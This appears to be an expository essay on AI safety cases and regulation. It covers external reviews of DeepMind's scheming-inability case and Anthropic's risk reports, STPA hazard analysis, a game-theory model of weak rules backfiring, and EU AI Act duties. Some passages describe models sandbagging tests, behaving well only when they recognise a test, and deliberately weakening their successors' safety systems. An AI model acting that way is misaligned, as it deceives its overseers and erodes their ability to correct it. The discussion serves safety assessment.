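DeepMind based the requirement for top human-level stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight had prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. This makes the case partly a control argument, because a less skilled AI is harmless only while it is being overseen. The reviewers noticed this confusion early but mention it only in an appendix, among the points they could have developed with more time. It deserved more space, because a developer with weaker oversight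 than DeepMind's could not rely on the same conclusion.

### Four person-months of review

The review team described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield had helped to develop for examining safety cases in other industries. DeepMind clarified the intended claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

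Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out possible routes to harm and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case could not justify deployment. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends, to counter the authors' natural wish to confirm their own conclusion.

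The reviewers found that several basic terms were unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work includes Search, Android and Chrome. It was also unclear whether Google had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini. The model's official description cited the safety case, but DeepMind may have intended the case as research. The reviewers judged it as support for a deployment decision, a much harsher standard than most research papers have to meet.

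They disputed the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to a privileged system made a bad change without stealth, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

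Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a proper counterexample. Nobody involved in either accident was hiding a hostile plan. But if ordinary checks can let through a disastrous mistake, they might also let through a deliberate change that looks like one. This undermines DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis in the paper to support that premise.

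For the second premise, the reviewers considered how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the tests 95 times in 100, and a model with it might still fail 50 times in 100, perhaps because the tests did not give it the tools it would have in deployment. Failing the tests would then multiply the odds that the model lacked the ability by only 95/50, or 1.9. The reviewers declined to publish such numbers because they found them too subjective. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

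A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for not proving that Gemini had not done so. This is a severe demand, because a low score for situational awareness cannot by itself rule out sandbagging. A model needs some situational awareness to recognise that it is being tested, so a low score is either correct or the work of a model aware enough to fake it. DeepMind would need different evidence, such as results after training the model hard to do well on the tests.

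The third counter-case concerned the company. Assessors in aviation and medical devices require more than product tests, so they also examine how the manufacturer works and whether it can be trusted to find and correct mistakes. Similarly, before the Tempe crash, an assessor would have learned little about Uber's lack of a safety division from a clean test-track result.

Barrett and colleagues also praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, commend DeepMind for releasing the tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the whole field. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, makes a similar point about the field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), warning that it is premature to talk of auditing safety claims until companies make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can check. DeepMind's case came closer to this than most,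 and its clarity is why six part-time reviewers could find so much to dispute.

### One component in eleven

A reviewer has to know what an AI system contains to judge a claim about what it can do. DeepMind had not described its system, so the reviewers modelled a typical internal deployment as eleven components in four layers. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests examined only one component, the language model.

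The last column of the table applies these layers to the doctors' notes software.

| Layer | Components in the reviewers' model | In the hospital's software |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews and can intervene | The manager who decides where to use the software; the doctor who reads the summary |
| Orchestration | Scaffold; assembly of the prompt and context; memory | The builder's program, its 150-word limit, its choice of notes and any stored summaries |
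| Inference | The language model | The developer's model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; tool gateway; monitors; logs; escalation and incident response | Permission to open records, the connection to the hospital's database, error logs, the route for complaints |

The surrounding components can add to the information available to a model. A prompt may include the name of the company it works for, retrieved documents may describe that company's procedures, and memory can carry details from one session to the next. A model that scores poorly on awareness when tested alone may therefore have much more information once deployed. The reviewers conclude that awareness is a matter of degree and depends partly on the deployment, which undermines any argument that treats it as something a model either has or lacks.

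DeepMind relied on human oversight in its argument without explaining what that oversight involved in practice. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between the person who sets the task, the person who examines the output and the person with authority to block an action or shut the system down. A reviewer who notices a problem but cannot stop the system provides little protection. People also tire, trust automation too much and miss alerts when there are too many, and an AI system can produce far more output than they have time to read.

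The wider view also covers harm that doesn't require a scheming model. As staff see an AI system do good work, they may give it more freedom and check it less, until nobody understands the code it has written. The organisation can then lose control in practice even if the model is trying to do what it was asked. The reviewers thought this was highly plausible without strong oversight. A misaligned model might also deliberately weaken the safety systems that its successors would face, which the reviewers rated as having low-to-moderate but rising plausibility.

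The reviewers' system model describes a typical deployment, so it cannot show that Google's actual controls were weak. A safety case with a wider boundary is also more fragile, because a change to any of the system's eleven components may invalidate it.

DeepMind could have made a valid claim about the model alone by stating that the claim covered only the model. *AI Safety* treats the boundary between component and system as relative. Assessors may evaluate a model, then treat it as one component of an agent, and treat that agent as a component of something larger. But they cannot apply a conclusion from one level to the next without checking the added parts.

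### Tracing an omitted allergy with STPA

A diagram of eleven boxes does not show which of them are dangerous. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers give reviewers a "control structure", a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The idea comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. Analysts use STPA to look for accidents caused by inadequate control, including accidents like the penicillin case, in which no part failed.

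The analyst begins with losses and hazards. The loss is an injury from a prescribed drug, and the hazard is a doctor prescribing from a summary that omits a recorded allergy to that drug. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint on the system, which must keep recorded allergies in view whenever a doctor prescribes.

The next step is to draw the control structure. The developer controls the model through training and updates. The builder controls the summaries through its prompt, its choice of notes and the screen layout. The hospital controls the doctors' working conditions, and the doctor controls the prescription. Feedback should travel back through complaints, error logs and test results. In the penicillin case, the hospital knew where its doctors recorded allergies, but the diagram would have shown no channel for passing that information to the builder.

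The analyst then examines how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to act when action is needed, or take an action that creates the hazard. It may also act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. For example, a doctor stops too soon if they begin to check the full notes but give up after two pages.

Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action even while trying to do the job well. The analyst can derive duties from these scenarios.

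| Party | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Releases an update before builders have tested it | Its own tests count stricter word limits as an improvement, and no builder has reported relying on the old behaviour | Give notice of the change and keep the old version available while builders test the new one |
| Application builder | Applies the 150-word limit to a long file with allergies at the end | It tested the limit on short files and never learned how this hospital arranges its notes | Show allergies in a separate field to which the limit does not apply |
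| Hospital | Shortens appointments while doctors have no other quick way to see allergies | It measures the time saved but not what the summaries leave out | Compare a sample of summaries with the full files before shortening appointments, and send any omissions to the builder |

The builder's duty is the most useful because it removes this omission whether or not the developer announces its updates. But the new field could also fail, for instance if an allergy appears only in a scanned letter. The builder should therefore make the field distinguish "no allergy recorded" from "allergies not found", and an analyst would have to repeat the steps for the new design.

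Two papers apply STPA to the most advanced models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that leading AI companies do not describe in detail any structured method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a control safety case and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to analyse loss of control. One constraint they derived is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

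Both papers present STPA as an addition to model tests. STPA produces no probabilities, so the hospital's analyst could not use it to tell whether longer appointments would prevent more injuries than a separate allergy field. It also takes a lot of work, since a diagram with 20 control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe gives 80 possibilities to examine. And the results depend on the diagram, so if the analyst forgets that the developer can change the model remotely, the dangerous update will not appear in the analysis. The York team's responsibility diagrams have the same weakness.

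### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the two traditions in this dispute upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety is the work developers do on a general-purpose model before anyone knows exactly how customers will use it. Downstream safety is the older practice of assessing a product in the setting where it will be used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home might need to limit its force around frail people, while the priority for the same robot in a factory might be a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy.

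The two groups of experts often use the same words for different things. DeepMind's 2024 framework listed "critical capability levels", such as the ability to automate cyberattacks or to speed up AI research. A downstream engineer would not call these abilities hazards, because whether an ability is harmful depends on how it is used. McDermid and colleagues compare them to "particular risks" in aviation, where one event can damage many systems at once. A bursting engine, for example, can sever electrical, hydraulic and fuel lines.

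They also suggest that upstream engineers could learn from the study of common-cause failure, in which one underlying problem makes several protections fail together. DeepMind's framework mentioned a safety case that would keep incidents below a set number. McDermid and colleagues interpret an "incident" as one safeguard triggering while others remain in place to prevent harm. This is more sensible than reading "incident" as a catastrophe, since any number of catastrophes above zero sounds unacceptable.

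That reading works only if the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two filters each miss 1 per cent of dangerous outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same output once in 10,000 times. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that some share *β* of failures affects both protections. With *q* for the failure rate of each filter, the chance that both fail is roughly

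*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

If *β* is 10 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, the result is about 0.108 per cent, roughly eleven times as high as under independence. Two filters built on the same general-purpose model could easily share that many mistakes. So could two copies of the model in the hospital's software, if the builder used the second to check the first's summaries, since both might misread the same abbreviation for penicillin. A simple program that searches the file for drug names would be less capable, but it would probably make different mistakes.

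Downstream engineers need to know what a general-purpose model can and cannot do. Car makers already have a standard procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, and they call such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this analysis hard even for a car's electric motor, and nobody can list every use of a language model.

They therefore favour a modular safety case, in which evidence about the model supports an argument about the system. The developer in the hospital case might show that its model keeps 99.9 per cent of the allergies listed under a clear heading in files of up to 20 pages. The heading and the length are assumptions that the builder has to check against the hospital's files. The builder would have found that this hospital puts allergies in the last lines without a heading, so the developer's evidence did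 not apply. It could then rearrange the files or run its own tests.

This arrangement divides the work sensibly, because the developer tests the model once for everybody and each builder needs to show only that its product meets the stated conditions. It depends on the developer stating those conditions precisely. A claim that the model "cannot scheme" would not help this hospital, because the allergy went missing without any scheming. The arrangement also requires updating both the model and the evidence. It will not catch every cascade like the one that produced the chatbot's report, because the conditions cover only the connections somebody thought to describe.

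### Anthropic's risk report

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing regular risk reports on its Claude models. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a deployed model's unwanted actions contributing to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company rated the equivalent risk as low.

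The August argument combines all three types that McDermid and colleagues describe. Anthropic began with inability, claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argued that they were probably trustworthy, because severe misalignment across many situations was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It was less confident in its last argument, control. If such hidden misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

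METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

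The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, though METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report persuaded the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. DeepMind's reviewers had no comparable access, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but could not check whether DeepMind's oversight worked.

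METR and Anthropic gave the same rating for partly different reasons, and the difference affects whether the risk will stay low as models improve. If the risk is low mainly because of the safeguards, it might stay low provided that the safeguards improve too. If it is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, it will rise as soon as they become more capable.

### When the model improves

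An inability argument depends on the margin between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause the harm. Suppose the relevant ability is the length of a task that a model can complete unaided, and that harm would require tasks *m* times as long as it can manage now. If that length doubles every *D* months, the margin lasts

*T* = *D* × log₂ *m* months.

With a fourfold margin and a doubling time of six months, the argument holds for a year. If the tests understate the model's ability by half, it holds for only six months. Better tools or a better scaffold can shorten that period further without any change to the model.

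Testing also becomes harder as models become more capable. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the model's mistakes, the trend from earlier models and information from Anthropic. A test can support an inability argument only if the model fails it, and METR did not have enough harder tests ready for Mythos 5.

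In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that is unsure whether it has crossed the threshold has lost some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

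The alternative arguments can also weaken as models become more capable. In a review of an earlier Claude model, METR cautioned in March that models' awareness of being tested might make alignment tests less reliable. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, so evidence of trustworthiness becomes weaker at about the time the developer needs it most. Control does not depend on the model's good intentions, but a more capable model is harder to control, as the constraint from Carlucci and colleagues implies. A developer that waits until its inability argument fails before improving its monitoring will start too late.

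Developers also add to the problem when they deliberately build abilities that customers want, such as an agent's understanding of its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues point out that planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's beliefs make a model more useful but can also contribute to stealth. DeepMind expected its case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable conditions for that limit. They wanted DeepMind to name the events that would require a new assessment, such as a jump in test scores, a change in deployment or a near miss.

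An expiry date matters even more to companies further along the supply chain. A builder that gives an agent access to hospital records may reduce its own monitoring because the developer has argued that the model cannot scheme. When the developer can no longer defend that argument, the builder has to restore the monitoring or revoke the access, and it cannot do either in time unless the developer warns it.

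## A game between a model developer and an application builder

A builder may cut back its monitoring because it trusts the developer's safety case, and a developer may cut back its safety work because it expects the builder to make up the difference. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, to examine how safety rules affect this relationship. They find that a weak rule for the builder alone can make the finished product less safe than no rule, an effect they call backfiring. Suitable rules for both companies can make the product safer and increase both their profits.

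### The order of play

The rules in the game are floors, meaning minimum levels of safety. Play has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a floor for the developer, the builder, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how much to invest and brings the technology to safety level *β*₀.
3. The builder sees the result and decides how far to raise it, bringing the finished product to *β*₁.
4. The companies sell the product and split the revenue.

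Either company can pull out, and then both earn nothing. Safety here covers anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as output filters, further training or research into unsafe uses.

The simplest form of the game comes from an earlier version of the paper, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari released in 2025 as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In it the companies invest only in safety, and their profits are

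*U*(developer) = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

*U*(builder) = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

Here *r* is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and *δ* is the developer's share of it. The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the developer's and the builder's costs. Because costs grow with the square of the investment, each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

### A worked example

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The builder then earns 0.5 per extra unit of safety, so it adds safety until the cost of adding more reaches 0.5 per unit, which happens at 0.25. The developer knows that the builder will add 0.25 regardless of how safe the model already is, so it makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, which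 leaves a profit of 0.1875.

The table compares this outcome with the results of five possible rules. The units have no real-world meaning.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Finished product's safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the builder | 0 | 0.38 | 0.1900 | 0.0456 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the builder | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
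| Floor of 1.0 on the builder | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

With no rule, the builder adds 0.25 to whatever safety the developer supplies, so all of the developer's contribution reaches the customer. Under a safety floor of 0.49, the builder has to bring the product to 0.49 even if the developer supplies nothing. The developer can then stop contributing, which saves its whole cost of 0.0625 and loses it only 0.005 in revenue. The builder supplies all the safety for almost no profit, but it would earn nothing if it dropped out.

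The same reasoning applies to any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by not investing, so it keeps investing and the rule has no effect. A floor just above 0.375 lowers the product's safety the most, by almost a quarter.

In the hospital case, suppose the software keeps 99 per cent of recorded allergies in its summaries, partly because the developer tests its model on medical files. If a law then requires builders to keep at least 98 per cent, the developer can drop those tests and leave the builder to reach that level alone.

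A floor at or above the level the product would have reached anyway cannot backfire unless it drives a company out of the market. A floor on the builder alone can raise safety to 1.0, the same level that floors on both companies reach. But the developer then invests just enough to stop the builder from pulling out, and keeps all the profit. The game assumes that a builder with no profit stays in business, but a real one would probably look for other work. So a regulator that cares only about safety may still want floors on both companies, to keep builders in the market.

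### Floors on both companies as a commitment device

The paired floors in the example increase each company's profit by a third. The companies do not reach this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue.

The developer and the builder could each promise to invest 0.5, but the builder moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the builder could add its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not invest 0.5. A floor of 1.0 on the builder removes this temptation. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, something that binds people to a promise they would otherwise have reason to break.

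An enforceable contract that set each company's safety level could achieve the same result as regulation. The game allows only contracts that split the revenue, so it may make regulation look more necessary than it is. However, a small builder usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms, so it may be unable to get a contract that sets safety levels.

A rule for both companies can also backfire if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 on the developer and 0.49 on the builder, the developer would cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product would still end up at 0.49. Raising the developer's floor to 0.25 would prevent this.

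### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues proved that in every safety-only game with costs of this kind, some weak floor on the builder backfires, provided both companies receive some of the revenue. They also proved that raising both companies slightly above their unregulated safety levels can always benefit both. The range of harmful floors grows with the developer's share of the revenue. In the example, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire if the developer received only a fifth of the revenue.

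The companies can also negotiate the split after they learn of the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their total profit under the 0.49 floor, the developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and supplies half of the safety, while the builder makes no profit. The product's safety still falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

The published paper adds performance, which covers how well the product does its job. Safety work can make improvements in performance cheaper or more expensive. For each company, let *p* and *s* set the costs of performance and safety, let *x* measure how much each raises the cost of the other, and let *r*(p) and *r*(s) be the revenue from a unit of each. Some weak floor on the builder backfires if, for both companies,

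*x* < the smallest of √(*ps*), *p* × *r*(s)/*r*(p) and *s* × *r*(p)/*r*(s).

If the costs and revenues all equal 1, this condition requires *x* to be less than 1. The condition ensures that the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. If they would invest nothing in safety, a rule could not make safety worse. For paired floors to benefit both companies, the theorem also requires that *x* not be too far below zero. When safety and performance strongly support each other, the companies may already invest enough for their own purposes.

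The published theorem places the harmful floor just below the developer's unregulated level, which seems to be a slip. In the example, that floor would be just under 0.25, which the builder would exceed even if the developer did nothing. The result holds for a floor just below the finished product's level, such as 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues simulated 105,651 pairs of floors with an equal split, then 49,686 games with different floors and splits. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods they tried, but only in a narrow range of cases, and it reduced safety only modestly. Floors that benefited both companies were more common.

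Performance gives the builder another source of income. If safety work and performance work do not affect each other's costs, and performance is worth as much as safety, each company earns a further 0.1875 from performance. Under the 0.49 floor, the builder would then earn 0.1924 in total, about half of what it earned with no rule. It could afford to do all the safety work, so the developer would not need to help it stay in business until the floor rose above 0.75.

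Safety rules can also change who works on performance. In the 2025 simulations, a safety floor on the builder alone led the developer to concentrate on performance and leave safety to the builder. The more safety and performance work interfered with each other, the less the builder invested in performance. When the two kinds of work supported each other and both companies had safety floors, both companies exceeded them.

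### One developer with several customers

A general-purpose model usually serves many builders. Suppose three builders use the same model to make medical, legal and financial software, on the terms of the worked example. The developer receives revenue from three products for a single investment, so with no rule it invests 0.75 and each product reaches 1.0.

If a law sets a floor of 0.9 for medical software alone, the developer does best by cutting its investment to 0.5. The medical builder then adds 0.4 to reach the floor. The legal and financial builders, which have no floor, add their usual 0.25, so their products fall to 0.75. In this case the rule does more harm to the products it does not cover. A floor on the model would protect all three products, although it would have to suit uses with very different risks.

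Products also differ in how safe they would be without a rule. If one medical product would reach a safety level of 0.3 and another 0.5, a floor of 0.49 could improve the first a lot and make the second slightly worse. A regulator would have to weigh the gain against the loss, since such a floor can still make patients safer overall.

### When the assumptions fail

In the game, safety is a single number that either company can increase. The builder of the hospital software can often make up for the developer's omissions, for example by showing allergies in a separate field, but it would find it much harder to correct a model's tendency to deceive. If the builder cannot meet its floor without the developer's help, a developer that withdraws that help has no product to earn from. Backfiring is therefore mainly a danger for hazards that either company could address.

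In the game, Laufer and colleagues also assume that the builder never makes the technology less safe. They acknowledge in a footnote to a June 2025 version of their paper that fine-tuning can reduce safety.

Enforcement in the game is perfect. Under the 0.49 floor, a builder whose developer has withdrawn earns 0.0049 by complying, but could earn 0.0625 by ignoring the floor and adding its usual 0.25. The expected penalty would have to exceed about 0.058 to prevent this. A developer that expected the builder to cheat would not withdraw, because withdrawing would reduce its own profit to 0.125. The worst result comes when the developer wrongly trusts the enforcement and withdraws, which lowers the product's safety to 0.25, half its level with no rule.

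Neither company pays damages in the game, but customers pay more for a safer product, which captures part of the effect of reputation. In the United States, however, tort law makes people compensate others for wrongful harm, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that it almost certainly already applies to developers for at least some harms.

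Making the developer pay damages increases safety in the example, but a floor on the builder can still backfire. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product also saves the developer 0.5 in damages. With no floor, the developer would invest 0.5 and the product would reach 0.75. With a floor of 0.7 on the builder, the developer would cut its investment to about 0.11 and the product would fall to 0.7. The developer could cut back because the damages depend on the safety of the finished product, which the builder has to bring to 0.7 anyway. Liability for the developer's own carelessness would work better, because the builder's efforts would not excuse it.

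The game has only one developer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition could reduce backfiring, since builders would prefer models whose developers had invested enough in safety. In the example, a builder under the 0.49 floor could increase its profit from 0.0049 to 0.1875 by switching to a rival developer that still invested 0.25. But a builder that switches models has to test its product again and may have to rebuild parts of it, so a developer can invest somewhat less in safety without losing the customer.

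### A model in which weak rules do not backfire

Tsoy (2026) replied in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* with a different game in which weak rules do no harm. It has one developer and several competing builders, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money. The companies can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

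The developer invests first, as in the other game, but only then negotiates a fee with each builder. This order matters because the developer's work saves the builders money, and the developer can capture part of that saving by charging a higher fee. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on the split before anyone invests, so a developer that saves the builder work receives no extra payment for it.

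Tsoy's builders also respond differently. Each has a target level of safety and adds whatever the developer's work lacks. Suppose the target is the equivalent of 100 training examples and the developer supplies 40. The builder adds 60, and a legal floor of 90 changes nothing because the builder would have reached 100 anyway. With a floor of 150, the builder would have to add 110. Tsoy proved that a strict floor on the finished product never reduces the developer's investment. It can increase that investment if the developer was already doing so much that the builders added nothing.

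In Tsoy's game, the developer may still invest too little in safety, because it recovers only part of what it saves the builders. The builders would be better off paying collectively for more safety, but each negotiates separately. A minimum safety requirement for the developer or a subsidy for its safety work can help. Very strict rules can make the technology unprofitable and drive companies away.

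Tsoy found that if the law moves part of the builders' liability to the developer without increasing the total, the developer passes the cost on through its fees, and the companies' investments and profits stay the same. New liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most of the costs, but otherwise it may reduce profits so much that investment falls.

The two games describe different commercial relationships. A large bank that negotiates its own contract can pay the developer more for a safer model, as in Tsoy's game. A small medical software company that pays a standard price cannot pay extra for a particular improvement. Tsoy's game also leaves out catastrophic accidents and assumes that the builders are alike and that the technology does not let one drive out the rest. Both games show what profit-seeking companies would do under stated assumptions, but neither measures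 how often real companies do it.

### Looking for withdrawal in practice

Laufer and colleagues say few real cases of AI safety regulation can be observed yet, so they offer comparisons from other industries. In the 1990s, American courts held the internet service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, but not its rival CompuServe, which did not moderate. Congress worried that this would discourage moderation and changed the law. The case shows that a badly designed rule can punish a company for taking care, whereas in the game the developer withdraws because somebody else has to do the work.

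Their comparison with Amazon is closer to the game. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving contractors that delivered parcels under financial and managerial pressure from Amazon. Amazon denied liability and said the contractors were responsible. Like the developer in the game, Amazon could influence safety while another firm carried the legal duty. But the investigations do not show that Amazon took more care before the law placed that duty on its contractors.

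A better test would compare a developer's safety work before and after a rule for builders took effect, preferably alongside that of a similar developer whose customers the rule did not cover. Researchers would need records of spending, tests and safeguards, which companies seldom publish. They would also have to account for improvements in the models, which might make a product safer even if the developer reduced its safety work.

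A single-round game also leaves out how passing one law affects the politics of the next. A weak law might make a stronger one easier to pass, or it might persuade legislators that they have done enough. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* finds the evidence unclear on which effect is larger. A floor of 0.38 that backfires this year could still be worthwhile if it led to a floor of 1.0 next year.

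### Charging whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

A rival principle in the economics of law assigns liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that research usually identifies the developer as this party. Organisations that use a model are less able to prevent harm when the model is more autonomous or when the developer knows much more about it than they do.

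In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an essay for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer proposes asking what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one will change what the others do, instead of searching for a single best-placed party. For example, if a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

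Sharing the work lowers the total cost in the game. In the worked example, a single company would have to spend 1.0 to bring safety to 1.0, while two companies that each did half would spend 0.5 in total. But if the builder's costs were nine times as high as the developer's, the cheapest arrangement would give the developer 90 per cent of the work and save only a tenth of what the developer would spend by doing everything. Enforcing a second duty could easily cost more than that, so the least-cost principle works well when one party is much better placed than the others.

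*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, qualifies the principle in a similar way. When several parties can each reduce harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in doing so. Lawmakers can therefore divide liability between them. For some discrimination claims over automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). The EU AI Act also places duties on developers and builders.

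The party that can take a precaution at the lowest cost can differ between tasks in the same accident. In the penicillin case, the builder could have kept allergies in view at the lowest cost, but only the developer could have given notice of the June update. If the law held only the builder liable, the builder would have to secure that notice by contract.

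## The EU AI Act: duties for models and duties for roles

The EU AI Act will make some of those contracts compulsory. A company that sells a high-risk AI system will need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help they must give it. The Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever anyone builds on them. It therefore combines the two approaches to safety, with one set of duties for model developers and another for those who sell or use products. As of December 2026, the European Commission can enforce the duties for models, but the duties for high-risk products will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

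### Duties that come with the model

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company has to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It also has to give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This documentation includes the model's intended tasks, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and how it connects to other software. Developers of free and open-source models need not supply the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

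In the penicillin case, Article 53 would have helped the builder only a little. It requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, so the documentation arguably should have covered the stricter treatment of length limits. But it doesn't require the developer to warn builders before an update takes effect, so a builder that had read the documentation in spring would have had no particular reason to read it again in June.

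The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The amount of computing is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If better methods let a developer match a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations with a third of the computing, the new model would take only 5 × 10²⁴. It would not be presumed to have systemic risk, although it could do just as much harm.

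Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks it may create. The developer must also protect the model against intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the transparency chapter promise to answer builders' justified requests for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A company that has not signed has to find another way to show the AI Office that it complies. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's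 *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. Only harmonised standards (technical standards officially recognised by the EU) can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Code also deals with responsibility inside the developer's own organisation. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of this part, Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities that a developer has to allocate:

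- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
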